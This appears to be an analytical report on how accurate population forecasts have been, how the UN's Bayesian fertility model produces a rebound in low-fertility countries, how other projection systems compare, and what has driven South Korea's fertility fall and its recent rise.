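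Keilman and Pham collected official forecasts made since the Second World War in 14 European countries. They included high and low variants as well as central ones because the agencies seldom said which they thought most likely. The average error in the TFR was 0.06 in the first year of a forecast and about 0.4 after 25 years. The long-range averages are less certain because they are based on fewer errors, with 94 for the twentieth year compared with 295 for the first. The next table shows the average error at three horizons and the level that one in ten errors exceeded.

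| Years ahead | Average error in TFR | One error in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Large errors were more common than the usual bell curve would imply. Keilman and Pham found that the errors fit an exponential distribution better, in which

probability of an error larger than x = e^(−x/m)

where m is the average error at that horizon. An error of more than three times the average then has a probability of about 5 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent if errors followed a bell curve centred on zero. They attribute the large errors to sudden changes in trend. Life expectancy, which improves gradually, produced errors much closer to a bell curve.

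Almost all the errors in the European fertility forecasts were overestimates. After 25 years, the forecasts were too high by slightly over 0.4 on average, nearly the same as the average error regardless of direction. The main reason is that so many forecasts were made just before or during the fall in fertility of the 1970s. In Denmark and Finland, where the fertility forecasts in the collection began only after most of that fall, forecasts for 15 to 20 years ahead were too low by about 0.1. This suggests that forecasters lean towards what they have recently seen or regard as normal, rather than always towards high fertility, and that the direction of the error depends on what happens next.

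The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) evaluated projections of total population by the UN, the World Bank and, in one case, the US Census Bureau. The average error for individual countries was 4.8 per cent after five years and 17 per cent after thirty, with smaller errors in industrial countries. The starting population was wrong by about 3 per cent on average, because forecasters often had to use old or incomplete censuses. Wrong starting levels also accounted for half of the explained variation in fertility errors.

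Errors in fertility assumptions matter more in longer forecasts. The National Research Council found that wrong fertility assumptions caused three to four times as much error in total population as wrong mortality assumptions did. Wrong migration assumptions caused at least as much error as wrong fertility assumptions, but their effect did not grow with time. Fertility errors grow partly because an error in the number of girls born later becomes an error in the number of mothers. If a forecaster assumes a TFR that is 10 per cent too high, projected births will be 10 per cent too high at first. Once the surplus girls reach childbearing age, the projection will also have 10 per cent too many mothers, so projected births will be 21 per cent too high.

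Nathan Keyfitz, in *The Limits of Population Forecasting* (1981), concluded that forecasts are informative for ten or twenty years, but that we do not know what the population will be beyond about a quarter of a century. A recent evaluation suggests a similar limit. Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, examined a forecast for Norway for 2003 to 2023 that gave probabilities for different outcomes. Twenty years ahead, the forecast was more accurate for births than for deaths among people aged 80 and over. Beyond twenty years, accuracy appears to decline much faster for births than for deaths at given ages.

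Better data and methods have not steadily reduced forecast errors. Keyfitz found that UN forecasts of population growth made in the late 1960s had only about two thirds of the error of those made in the late 1950s, but the National Research Council found no further improvement on that scale from the 1970s on. Forecasts of the year 2000 became more accurate over time mainly because 2000 was getting closer. In the 25 years before 2008, forecasters learned a good deal, but little of it helped them to predict the next change in trend. Keilman compared official forecasts from 14 European countries in 2008 and found that they had not become more accurate over that period.

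### Why the world total can look accurate

The UN's projections look much more accurate for the whole world than for single countries. Its 1958 projection of 6.28 billion people in 2000 was 3.6 per cent too high. The National Research Council puts the average error in the UN's projections for 2000, made from 1958 onwards, at 2.8 per cent.

This accuracy is partly due to the fact that most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years. A projection's error is therefore larger as a share of population growth than as a share of the total population. In 1973 the UN expected the world to gain 3.2 billion people between 1965 and 2000, but it gained 2.7 billion. The projected total for 2000 was about 6 per cent too high, while the projected growth was about 19 per cent too high.

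When country forecasts are added together, overestimates for some countries also offset underestimates for others. Migration errors disappear from the world total because everyone who leaves one country enters another. Forecasts made in 1972 for countries' populations in 2000 were wrong by 18 per cent on average, but the average error was 8 per cent when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to offset each other.

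Errors at different ages can also offset each other, so a nearly correct total can be of little use for planning schools or nursing homes. In the UN's 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the number of children under five was 12 per cent too high on average, and the number of people aged 80 and over was 12 per cent too low.

The UN's 2000 revision shows how little we can learn about low-fertility countries from the world total. It projected 8.27 billion people for 2030, which Duncan and Wilson expected to prove too high. But the UN Population Division put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and at the current growth rate it will pass 8.27 billion around 2026. The projection for 2030 will therefore almost certainly prove too low, even though the revision overestimated fertility in China and India. People elsewhere must have had more children or lived longer than the UN expected,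 by enough to outweigh those errors.

Errors in fertility forecasts for rich countries cancel out less than independent errors would, because the same changes in trend affect many countries at once. In Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where fertility fell steeply at about the same time, Keilman and Pham found that large errors in one country tended to go with large errors in the others. For forecasts five years ahead, the correlations among these countries averaged 0.67. Because the forecasts for all five missed the same fall, their errors provide much less evidence than five separate mistakes would. The pattern was less stable across the other countries, and at 15 years there were too few forecasts to draw many conclusions.

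Burn-Murdoch's advice is to use such estimates with caution and "probably err on the low side". Erring low would have improved most forecasts for low-fertility countries since the late 1960s, but it would have made those of the 1930s even worse and would have been wrong for much of Europe in 2000. Lowering every forecast by the average past error assumes that the next surprise will resemble the recent ones, as forecasters assumed when they projected that the baby boom would continue.

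## How do today's models project fertility once it is low?

Up to its 2008 revision, the United Nations projected that a TFR below 1.85 would rise by 0.05 every five years until it reached 1.85, then stay there. For countries above that level, an analyst chose one of three standard curves of decline. Since the 2010 revision, the medium variant has come from a statistical model fitted to the fertility histories of many countries. In this model, low fertility still tends towards a long-run level, and that tendency produces most of the projected rebound.

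### The UN model's three phases

*Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2010) divides each country's fertility history into three phases. In the first phase, before the transition, fertility is high and stable or rising. Every country has left this phase, so the model does not project it. In the decline phase, fertility falls from a high level to replacement or below. In the low phase, it recovers and then fluctuates around a long-run level.

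The equation for the decline phase works in five-year steps:

next TFR = current TFR − expected fall + random error

The expected fall in the TFR is small when the TFR is high, largest partway through the transition, and small again near replacement. The model produces this pattern by adding two S-shaped (logistic) curves, one for the acceleration of the decline and one for its slowdown. Thailand's expected fall peaked at about one child per woman in five years, and India's at about 0.4. The expected fall is zero below a TFR of 1, so any further decline in the model comes from random errors.

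Each country's curve has five parameters, and there were at most 11 five-year changes since 1950 from which to estimate them. Alkema and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats each country's parameters as draws from a worldwide distribution and gives a range of plausible values for each. The longer a country's record of decline, the more its curve reflects its own history rather than the world average.

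A country enters the low phase once its TFR has risen in two consecutive five-year periods while below 2. By 2010, 20 countries and areas had done so: 18 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong had not, although all four had been below replacement for decades.

The rule for simulated futures is looser. A simulated path enters the low phase at its first rise after the decline is nearly over. For a country already below 1, the expected fall is zero and a random error is positive half the time, so about half of the simulated paths enter the low phase at the first step and three quarters by the second, even if the country has never had a recovery.

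### Where the rebound comes from

In the low phase, a different equation applies:

next TFR = m + p × (current TFR − m) + random error

Here m is the country's long-run level and p, which is below 1, is the share of the gap between the current TFR and m that remains after one step. If p is 0.9, a tenth of the gap closes every five years. Leaving out the random errors, the TFR after n steps is

m + pⁿ × (starting TFR − m)

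The next table starts a country at 0.75, with p = 0.9, and changes only m.

| Long-run level (m) | After 5 steps (25 years) | After 10 steps (50 years) | After 20 steps (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Lowering m from 1.6 to 1.2 removes almost half of the rise over fifty years, and setting it at the current rate removes all of it. With m at 1.6 and p at 0.95, the rate would reach only 1.09 after ten steps. But p affects only how fast the rate rises, while m determines whether it rises and where it ends up. The equation doesn't include the recent trend, so a country that has just fallen by half a child per woman to 0.75 gets the same projection as one that has been at 0.75 for decades.

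Alkema and colleagues set m at 2.1 for every country and estimated p at 0.906. Starting from Italy's TFR of 1.38 in 2005–10, the equation gives 1.77 by 2045–50 and 1.98 by the end of the century. The full model's median projections were 1.76 and 1.97, so the pull towards 2.1 accounts for almost all of the projected recovery. With m at 1.75 and the same p, the equation would give only 1.58 by 2045–50.

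Alkema and colleagues assumed the value of 2.1, justifying it by a general consensus that fertility stays close to replacement after the transition, but they estimated p from data. They used 52 observations in the 20 countries and areas in the low phase. A country counted as being in that phase only if its fertility had risen twice, and the second rise was one of its observations, so at least 20 of the 52 had to be rises. Countries where fertility had fallen very low without recovering contributed nothing to the estimate.

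### From a fixed level to an estimated one

Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu objected that the assumed recovery mainly reflected European experience, and that there was no reason to expect the same in East Asia. The model's developers did not fully accept this, but in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* they proposed a version in which each country has its own m and p, drawn from a shared distribution as in the decline phase. They capped the average m at 2.1 and otherwise estimated it from the data.

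When they fitted this version to the 21 countries then in the low phase, the average m was almost certainly above 1.6, and most countries' projections hardly changed. The exception was Singapore, whose projected fertility now tended towards 1.5 instead of 2.1. Singapore was the only one of the five Asian economies named by the critics that had entered the low phase, so the little Asian evidence there was supported the critics. Even 1.5 now looks high for Singapore, whose TFR was 0.87 in 2025.

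Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery report in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (2022) that the software behind the UN's projections has allowed country-specific levels since 2013. Their update lets the software work with single years, although entry into the low phase still depends on five-year averages. A yearly p has to be closer to 1 than a five-year p, because closing a tenth of the gap in five years means closing only about 2 per cent of it each year.

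In the annual version, recent changes also affect projections during the decline phase. If a country's fertility falls faster than its curve implies, about 70 per cent of the deviation typically carries over to the next year. The effect shrinks each year, so an extra fall of 0.05 this year adds less than 0.01 to the fall five years later.

The original selection problem remains even when m is estimated. A country that has never had two consecutive rises has no low-phase data of its own, so its m is estimated from the countries that have recovered.

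The effect is visible in the UN's 2019 revision. Pelletier (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the projected median fertility trajectories*, compared every country's TFR in 2015–20 with its projected TFR for 2095–2100. The best-fitting line was

TFR in 2095–2100 = 1.51 + 0.12 × TFR in 2015–20

On this line, a country at 1.0 ends the century at about 1.63 and a country at 2.0 ends it at about 1.75, so a difference of one child per woman shrinks to roughly an eighth of a child. The line accounts for 70 per cent of the variation, and individual countries depart from it, but the convergence is strong.

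Fernández-Villaverde, quoted by Pielke, thinks the rebound in the UN's projections "does not make a lot of sense", and gives South Korea as one of several examples. The UN no longer expects a quick return to replacement. Its 2024 revision puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1 per cent for the 24 countries with a TFR below 1.4 whose populations have already peaked. This does not rule out a partial rebound.

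### Changing the inputs and the reference class

Pelletier, who works at the UN Population Division, also tested how much the model's central projections change when its inputs change. The tests covered countries with high fertility, so they don't directly check the low-phase equation. They show that the decline curve can respond strongly to small or uncertain differences in the data.

Raising Niger's estimated TFR by 0.05 for 2010–15 and by 0.2 for 2015–20 raised its projected TFR for later years by up to 0.44. Changing Angola's estimates for 1950–70 substantially altered its projection for this century, although no data exist on fertility in those years. Afghanistan and Côte d'Ivoire had nearly the same estimated TFR in 2015–20, at 4.56 and 4.68, but the UN projected that by 2045–50 it would be 2.3 in Afghanistan and 3.4 in Côte d'Ivoire.

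The practical consequences were largest in Uganda. A 2014 census put its TFR at 5.8, and a 2016 survey put it at 5.4. Between the 2017 and 2019 revisions, the UN cut Uganda's projected population in 2100 from 214 million to 137 million, and revised fertility accounted for 93 per cent of the difference. Where a country's data are unreliable, Pelletier recommended giving less weight to its own past and more to the experience of a broader group of countries.

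Choosing the group means choosing a reference class, the set of comparable cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate. In *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico*, Rosario Santos, Mattei and Pericchi Guerra (2023) tested a narrower class for Puerto Rico, where the TFR had fallen from 2.1 in 2000 to 0.9 in 2021. Both the UN and the US Census Bureau nevertheless projected a rise to 1.5 by 2050. Rosario Santos and colleagues updated the Puerto Rican data and ran the UN's model twice, once with all countries and once with only 17 whose TFR was no higher than 1.5.

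| Countries used | Median TFR in 2050 | 95 per cent interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.76–1.67 | 0.91 |
| 17 with low fertility | 1.10 | 0.56–1.77 | 1.21 |

Narrowing the reference class lowered the median by only 0.04. Both versions were about 0.4 below the official projections, which suggests that the updated data mattered much more than the choice of countries, at least compared with the UN's projection from the same kind of model. The small effect also makes sense given the low phase, because a low-fertility country still has to rise twice before it can inform m, so a group of 17 such countries retains the bias towards recoveries.

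The interval widened by about a third, a larger change than the median's. Rosario Santos and colleagues also ran both versions as if the year were 2000. Puerto Rico's actual TFR fell outside the 95 per cent interval after 2014 in the version with all countries, but stayed inside until 2020 in the version with 17. This supports the narrower class less than it seems to, because the 17 countries were selected using fertility rates recorded long after 2000. Puerto Rico was at replacement in 2000, so a forecaster would have had no reason to group it with countries below 1.5.

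### Other projection systems

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecasts completed cohort fertility and derives yearly rates from it. In the version that Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2020, completed fertility depends mainly on women's schooling and access to contraception. Both keep improving in the forecast, so fertility in poorer countries falls faster than the UN expects. The model does not require low fertility to return to replacement. But schooling and contraception explain little of the variation among rich countries. Both are widespread in France and South Korea, yet the TFR is 1.64 in France and 0.73 in South Korea.

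The Wittgenstein Centre relies more on judgement. It asks population experts how different influences will affect fertility, then uses their answers to set a path for each country, with separate rates for women at different levels of education. This lets forecasters consider questions that equations leave out, such as whether East Asian working hours will fall. It also makes the forecast depend on what the experts currently regard as normal.

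IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes how the demographer Samir KC extended the centre's projections to 2300. In the central scenario, all countries gradually converge on a TFR of 1.75. World population peaks around 2080, falls by 2.4 per cent by 2100, and then by another 58 per cent to about 4.2 billion in 2300. Working backwards from those figures gives a peak of just over 10 billion.

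The simplest alternative is to hold every country's current rates constant. For a country with a TFR of 0.75, this means no rebound and no further fall. The assumption is much less plausible for the world, because high-fertility countries would keep growing and make up an ever larger share of the total, and world population would never peak. Sub-Saharan Africa's TFR is 4.26, so even with a replacement level of 2.5, each generation there would be 1.7 times the size of the last.

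| Projection | What determines the path of low fertility | World peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 revision | Estimated long-run level for each country | About 10.3 billion, mid-2080s |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, 2020 | Schooling and access to contraception | 9.7 billion, 2064 |
| Wittgenstein Centre, central scenario | Expert judgement, by level of education | Just over 10 billion, around 2080 |
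| Constant rates in every country | Current rates | None |
| *Long-term population projections* | UN's 2022 path until 2100, then a chosen level | 10.4 billion, 2086 |

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect an earlier and lower peak than any of these, at about 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

The projected peak in world population is a poor test of what a model assumes about very low fertility, because the peak depends mostly on population momentum and on how fast fertility falls in Africa. China has roughly 9 million births a year at a TFR of about 1.0, so a rise to 1.4 would add fewer than 4 million births a year to the world's 132 million.

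Long-run fertility matters far more after the peak. The highest of KC's four scenarios is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300, when they range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

*Long-term population projections*, by Dean Spears, Sangita Vyas and colleagues, isolates the effect of a rebound. It follows the UN's medium path until 2100, then moves each country's birth rates by 3 per cent every five years until they reach a chosen level. If that level is 1.2 children per woman, world population falls below 1 billion in 2340 and below 500 million in 2380. If it is 1.5, those dates become 2400 and 2470.

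A second set of scenarios adds a return to replacement fertility. If the return begins in 2125, world population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, population settles at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility was beforehand. The delay matters because replacement fertility keeps a population at the size it has reached and doesn't reverse earlier decline. All of these scenarios include the rebound that the UN projects for low-fertility countries up to 2100. Spears, Vyas and colleagues don't attach probabilities to any of them.

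### The case for and against assuming a rebound

The best argument for a rebound is the tempo effect. Alkema and colleagues recount that in 2003, Wolfgang Lutz, Brian O'Neill and Sergei Scherbov expected European fertility to rise from about 1.5 to 1.8 for this reason. On this view, holding a depressed TFR constant is a pessimistic forecast, because it assumes women will keep postponing births at the same pace indefinitely.

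But the end of postponement would raise the TFR only to the level of completed fertility. If women average 1.6 children over their lives, that recovery is no reason to set m at 2.1.

Past recoveries are also evidence for a rebound, although few lasted. When Alkema and colleagues wrote, the United States was the only country where fertility had fallen below replacement and then returned to it. Its TFR rose from about 1.75 in the mid-1970s to 2.09 in 2005–10, but is now 1.62.

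Geruso and Spears avoid the problem of delayed births by looking at completed fertility. In 24 countries with good records, completed fertility has at some point fallen below 1.9 children per woman. No later generation in any of them has reached 2.1, according to their article as quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026). They also find no policy that has lastingly restored replacement fertility. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, which raised the TFR for a while but did not change completed fertility.

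A full return would require parents to have more children and fewer people to remain childless. Across the countries Geruso and Spears examine, rising childlessness accounts for 37 per cent of the fall in completed fertility between women born in 1956 and women born in 1976. The rest comes from mothers having fewer children. Geruso and Spears conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely future for the world.

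Their record of 24 countries is good evidence against setting m at 2.1. It's weaker evidence about coming centuries, because only a few generations have completed their childbearing since fertility fell so low, and the countries share much of their recent history. It also doesn't rule out partial recoveries, since a country whose completed fertility rose from 1.3 to 1.7 would still count as never having returned to replacement.

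The expectation of a return to replacement has weakened even among the UN model's developers. *Long-term population projections* cites a 2023 estimate by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that world fertility has a 90 per cent chance of being below replacement in 2250, and the same chance in 2300. Some people who expect low fertility do not fear it, as Marois and Lutz (2026) illustrate in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*.

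A modest rebound is therefore a reasonable assumption where births are still moving to later ages and completed fertility is not falling. Where completed fertility is also falling, forecasters need some other reason to expect a rise, and constant rates seem a better starting point. The choice matters well before 2100. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) reports that the 75-year deficit of Social Security, the American public pension system, is 18 per cent higher as a share of payroll if fertility stays low.

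### What a 95 per cent interval covers

The UN makes probabilistic projections by simulating many possible fertility paths for each country. The 95 per cent interval for a given year excludes the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the simulated values. It applies to each year separately, so the chance that a path will leave the interval at some point is greater than 5 per cent. The UN does not assign such probabilities to its high and low variants.

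The interval includes random errors of the size seen in the past and uncertainty about the decline curve. In the 2010 version, it included no uncertainty about m, which was 2.1 in every simulation. With random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.09, the 95 per cent interval for the distant future was

2.1 ± 1.96 × 0.09 / √(1 − 0.906²) = 2.1 ± 0.42

or 1.68 to 2.52. Taken literally, any given country had only a 2.5 per cent chance of being below 1.68 in a given year of the distant future. With m at 1.6, the same calculation gives 1.18 to 2.02. Estimating m for each country brings some of this uncertainty into the interval, but only as much as the recovered countries suggest.

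Alkema and colleagues illustrated their model with six countries. Three of the six, Italy, China and the United States, were already below replacement or close to it. Applying the low-phase equation to the TFRs of 2005–10 gives 95 per cent intervals for 2020–25 of 1.29 to 1.84 for Italy and 1.81 to 2.37 for the United States. The UN's figures for 2024 are 1.21 and 1.62, both below these intervals. China's 80 per cent interval for 2045–50 had a lower bound of 1.08, but its TFR was already 1.01 in 2024.

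These three misses are not independent, because fertility fell in many countries at once. In tests that started in 1980 and 1995, the model's intervals contained about the right share of outcomes. But the whole data set had only 52 low-phase observations, so those tests mainly checked the decline curve.

Intervals for population size leave out further sources of error. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* lists uncertainty about the starting population, the sex ratio at birth, the ages at which women give birth, and migration. It adds that fertility errors in different countries may be more closely related than the model allows, which would make intervals for regional totals too narrow. The original model also treated estimates of past fertility as exact, a problem that Liu and colleagues have since addressed. Pelletier shows how much this can matter with the example of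 Uganda, whose projected population for 2100 in the 2017 revision was above the top of the 80 per cent interval published two years later.

No interval of this type covers the possibility that the model itself is wrong, for example because fertility has no stable long-run level. One way to allow for such errors is to base intervals on the errors of past forecasts. A European project did this for countries below replacement, and its 80 per cent intervals were about 1.7 children wide on average, compared with about 0.6 in the UN model. Alkema and colleagues defend the narrower intervals by arguing that their method would have made smaller errors than past forecasters did. That may be true, but they designed the method knowing how fertility had changed. The wider intervals, however, exclude very little. An interval of that width centred on a TFR of 1.4 would run from 0.55 to 2.25.

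## What happened to fertility in South Korea?

South Korea's total fertility rate fell from about six in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023, pausing near 1.2 for about a decade. It has risen since then.

| Year | TFR |
|---|---|
| 1960 | about 6 |
| 1978 | about 3 |
| 1984 | first below 2.1 |
| 2005 | 1.08 |
| 2015 | 1.24 |
| 2018 | 0.98 |
| 2020 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 0.80 |

The government wanted the first part of this fall. Works in Progress' *Why is South Korean fertility so low?* reports that the military junta that took power in 1961 put a family planning unit in every hospital. Later governments gave sterilised parents of small families priority for public housing. The TFR halved in 18 years, while comparable falls took 82 years in the United States and 96 in Britain. The government kept its targets for limiting population until 1994, ten years after fertility fell below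 replacement, and began to encourage births only in 2005.

The second large fall began after 2015, a decade into the state's efforts to raise fertility. Annual births dropped from 438,000 to 230,000 by 2023. The next table shows births per 1,000 women at the main childbearing ages. The figures up to 2023 come from *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications* (Lee, 2026), a study from a state research institute, and those for 2025 come from *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026).

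| Age | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 30–34 | 116.7 | 78.9 | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| 35–39 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 52.1 |

Between 2015 and 2023 the TFR fell by 0.52. Women in their late twenties account for 0.21 of that fall, women in their early thirties for 0.25, and women in their late thirties for only 0.03. This last group has contributed more than any other age group to the rise since 2023.

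### The figures for 2026

The rise sped up in 2026. South Koreans had 218,896 babies in the first nine months of the year, 14.3 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). This was the fastest growth for any January-to-September period since the series began in 1981. The TFR was 0.95 in the first quarter, 0.88 in the second and 0.90 in the third, as 이 (2026) reports in *9월 출생아 8년 만에 최대…3분기 출산율도 8년 만에 0.9명대*. Because births vary with the season, the third-quarter rate is best compared with the rate of 0.81 in the third quarter of 2025.

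The statistics ministry is cautious about whether the fertility rate for the whole of 2026 will reach 0.90. For that to happen, the fourth-quarter rate would have to be about 0.87. Births in the last quarter of 2025 imply a rate of roughly 0.78, and growth of 12 per cent, the same as in the third quarter, would raise it to 0.87. The rate for the year should therefore be very close to 0.90. Even with no growth in the fourth quarter, there would be about 282,000 births in 2026, more than in any year since 2019.

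South Korean couples usually marry before having children. They registered 16,299 marriages in September 2026, 11.7 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The ministry attributes the fall to the Chuseok harvest holiday and a new grant for newlyweds.

Chuseok explains most of the fall in marriages in September 2026. Official statistics count marriages in the month they are registered, and 김 (2026) points out in *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* that the holiday fell in September in 2026 but in October in 2025. September therefore had 20 working days in 2026, compared with 22 the year before. Marriages per working day fell from 839 to 815, or about 3 per cent. The fall also looked larger because marriages had risen by 20.1 per cent in September 2025, largely because Chuseok had fallen in September in 2024. The October 2026 figures will probably look too good because October 2025 included the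 holiday, so the two months together will be a better guide than either alone.

The grant may explain some of the remaining 3 per cent. Under the draft budget, couples who register their marriage from 1 January 2027 would receive 1 million won (소, 2026, *2027년부터 결혼만 하면 100만원 준다?*). A couple who held their wedding in September therefore have a good reason to wait until January to register, but waiting need not delay a child.

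But growth in marriages was already slowing, from 14.8 per cent in 2024 to 8.1 per cent in 2025 and 3.4 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, marriages fell by 0.8 per cent. The decline came from remarriages, which dropped by more than a tenth, while first marriages, which matter more for births, still increased.

Marriage registrations are also an imperfect record of when couples start living together. Many newlyweds delay registering because their joint income can disqualify them from housing loans. The number who waited more than a year was 29,348 in 2022 and rose by 60 per cent over the next three years, according to 이데일리's *"결혼식은 했는데 혼인신고는 안 해요"…3년새 60% 늘어난 이유* (2026). The recent growth in registered marriages therefore partly reflects earlier weddings, and the count still omits recent weddings that couples have not yet registered.

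### Fewer marriages, and few births outside them

Works in Progress puts the share of South Korean babies with unmarried parents at 3 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the United States and 55 per cent in Sweden. The share has been growing, perhaps partly because some couples have a wedding but don't register the marriage. The share is still so low that a fall in marriage leads almost directly to a fall in births.

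The share of women aged 30–34 who had ever married fell from 89 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2024. Among women aged 25–29, it fell from 60 to 11 per cent. The 2024 figures leave out cohabiting couples, whom the earlier censuses included, but cohabitation is too rare to explain changes of this size.

Lee estimates how much this matters by dividing the yearly change in births among changes in the number of women, the share who are married, and the birth rates of married and unmarried women. Lee bases each factor's portion on how much births would have changed if only that factor had changed. Births to women aged 25–44 fell by 18,398 in 2023. The decline in the share of women under 35 who were married accounted for 11,249 of that, and lower birth rates among married women in their thirties accounted for 4,737.

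Delay can't explain the whole decline in marriage. In *Tracking the decline of first marriage in South Korea*, Yoo (2026) adjusts first marriage rates for rising ages at marriage, much as demographers adjust the TFR, and still finds a sustained decline for both sexes. Childlessness within marriage has also increased, and Lee reports that it is growing even among couples who registered their marriage in the past seven years. Each additional marriage would therefore lead to fewer births, on average, than it used to.

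None of this explains why fewer people married. The usual explanations are the harm motherhood does to women's careers, the cost of housing and schooling, and conflict between men and women. They have to explain both why fertility is lower in South Korea than in other rich countries and why it fell by 42 per cent in the eight years after 2015. The evidence that they explain the difference between countries is much better than the evidence that they explain the fall.

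### Work and motherhood

In South Korea, 73 per cent of single women without children have a job, about the same share as men, compared with 56 per cent of mothers. Over the ten years after a first birth, mothers' employment falls by 49 per cent relative to fathers', according to Works in Progress. The fall is about a quarter in the United States and 9 per cent in Sweden. South Korean mothers' earnings are 66 per cent lower by the time the child is ten, compared with 31 per cent in the United States and 32 per cent in Sweden.

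The labour market is part of the reason. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) analysis, summarised on the blog Conversable Economist, describes a "dual structure" of secure, well-paid jobs with long hours and insecure jobs with few prospects. A woman who leaves a secure job to look after a child will find it very hard to get another.

These penalties convincingly explain why an educated South Korean woman might have fewer children than a similar woman in Sweden. They explain the fall after 2015 less convincingly, because long hours and hostile employers were not new. They could still have contributed to the fall if more women had careers to lose.

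### Housing and education

The IMF estimated that in early 2024 loan repayments on a median-priced home would take about 63 per cent of a median family income. In the Seoul area they would take 151 per cent, so buying a home there requires help from parents or a much higher income.

Fertility is lowest in Seoul, at 0.63 in 2025. But it was only 0.74 in Busan, where homes are far cheaper, and 1.09 in South Jeolla, the province with the highest rate. Even at South Jeolla's rate, South Korea would have lower fertility than Finland or Japan. Regional rates also depend on migration, since young people move to Seoul to study and work, and many leave when they start a family. In 2026 births grew faster in Seoul than in any other city or province, by 17.3 per cent in nine months, so expensive housing has evidently not prevented a rise.

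Education has become more expensive at about the same time as fertility has fallen. In 2023, 78.5 per cent of school pupils had private tutoring, mostly to compete for places at prestigious universities. Average spending per pupil had risen sharply since 2015, to roughly 10 per cent of household disposable income. Works in Progress calls this an arms race, because a family that spends more gains only at the expense of other families. Parents who expect to pay this much have a reason to stop at one child, but it is less obvious why they would have none.

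Conversable Economist suggests that such pressures could ease by themselves, as a smaller population makes homes cheaper and universities less selective. This would push births up when there are too few, an effect that transition theory lacks. So far this has not happened in education, where competition for the best universities has kept spending on tutoring high even though the number of children halved between 1990 and 2023.

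Official statistics that follow the same people over time show that money matters, but not how much. In *32세 남성 결혼 '83년생 43%→'92년생 23%…소득 높으면 3년 내 출산 2.1배*, 김 (2026) reports that among men born in 1989, 25.0 per cent of those who earned more than average in regular jobs became fathers between 32 and 35, compared with 11.8 per cent of those who earned less. The gap was similar between men who owned a home at 32 and men who did not, though 김 notes that some may have bought a home because they were planning to marry.

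The same statistics show that marriage fell even among the men who could best afford it. Among men who were single at 32 and earned more than average, 38.7 per cent of those born in 1984 married within three years, compared with 26.9 per cent of those born in 1989. Among men who earned less, the share fell from 22.0 to 14.3 per cent. The proportional decline was only slightly steeper for the lower earners, so low incomes and insecure jobs can't be the main reason marriage fell.

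### Gender conflict and very fast growth

Young South Korean men and women disagree about politics to an unusual degree, and people who distrust each other may well be less likely to marry. In 2018, 77 per cent of men under 30 supported the MeToo movement against sexual harassment, but by 2021 only 29 per cent did. In the presidential election of June 2025, two conservative candidates together won 74 per cent of the vote among men in their twenties and 36 per cent among women of that age.

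However, the timing fits poorly. Fertility had already been falling for more than two years when the MeToo movement began in South Korea, and marriages grew by 8.1 per cent in 2025, the year of that election. Works in Progress also mentions that sex-selective abortion left 115 men for every 100 women among today's 30-year-olds. This makes it harder for men to find a wife, but it should make it easier for women to find a husband, which matters more for the TFR because it measures births per woman.

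In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, the economist Claudia Goldin offers a broader explanation. She notes that several countries with very low fertility today, including South Korea, Japan, Italy and Spain, grew very fast in the decades after the Second World War, while countries such as Sweden and the United States grew more steadily. Fast growth gave women education and paid work within a generation, but beliefs about who should look after the home and the children changed more slowly, because people absorb them from their parents. Women have more to gain from changing the traditional division of work and men from keeping it, so couples come into conflict, and women who can't rely on a husband's help have fewer children.

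This could explain why the motherhood penalty is so large in South Korea, and why 53 per cent of South Koreans still agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. But the comparison covers only a few countries, and those that grew fast have other things in common, such as few births outside marriage when fertility fell. The argument also seems to imply that the conflict should fade once people whose parents grew up in a modern economy reach adulthood. But South Koreans born in the early 1990s, whose parents were children during the boom, have married much less than people born nine years earlier. Goldin's account therefore explains the low level of fertility better than the recent fall, unless beliefs take several generations to adjust.

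### How much was delay?

*Ultra-low fertility in South Korea* (Yoo and Sobotka, 2018) is the main study of the tempo effect in the country and covers 1981 to 2015. Yoo and Sobotka found that delay was strongest in the early 2000s, when the TFR first became extremely low. Their adjusted rate, which removes the effect of delay, did not fall to 1.5 until 2014, when the ordinary rate was about 1.2. Much of the alarm in 2005 was therefore about postponed births.

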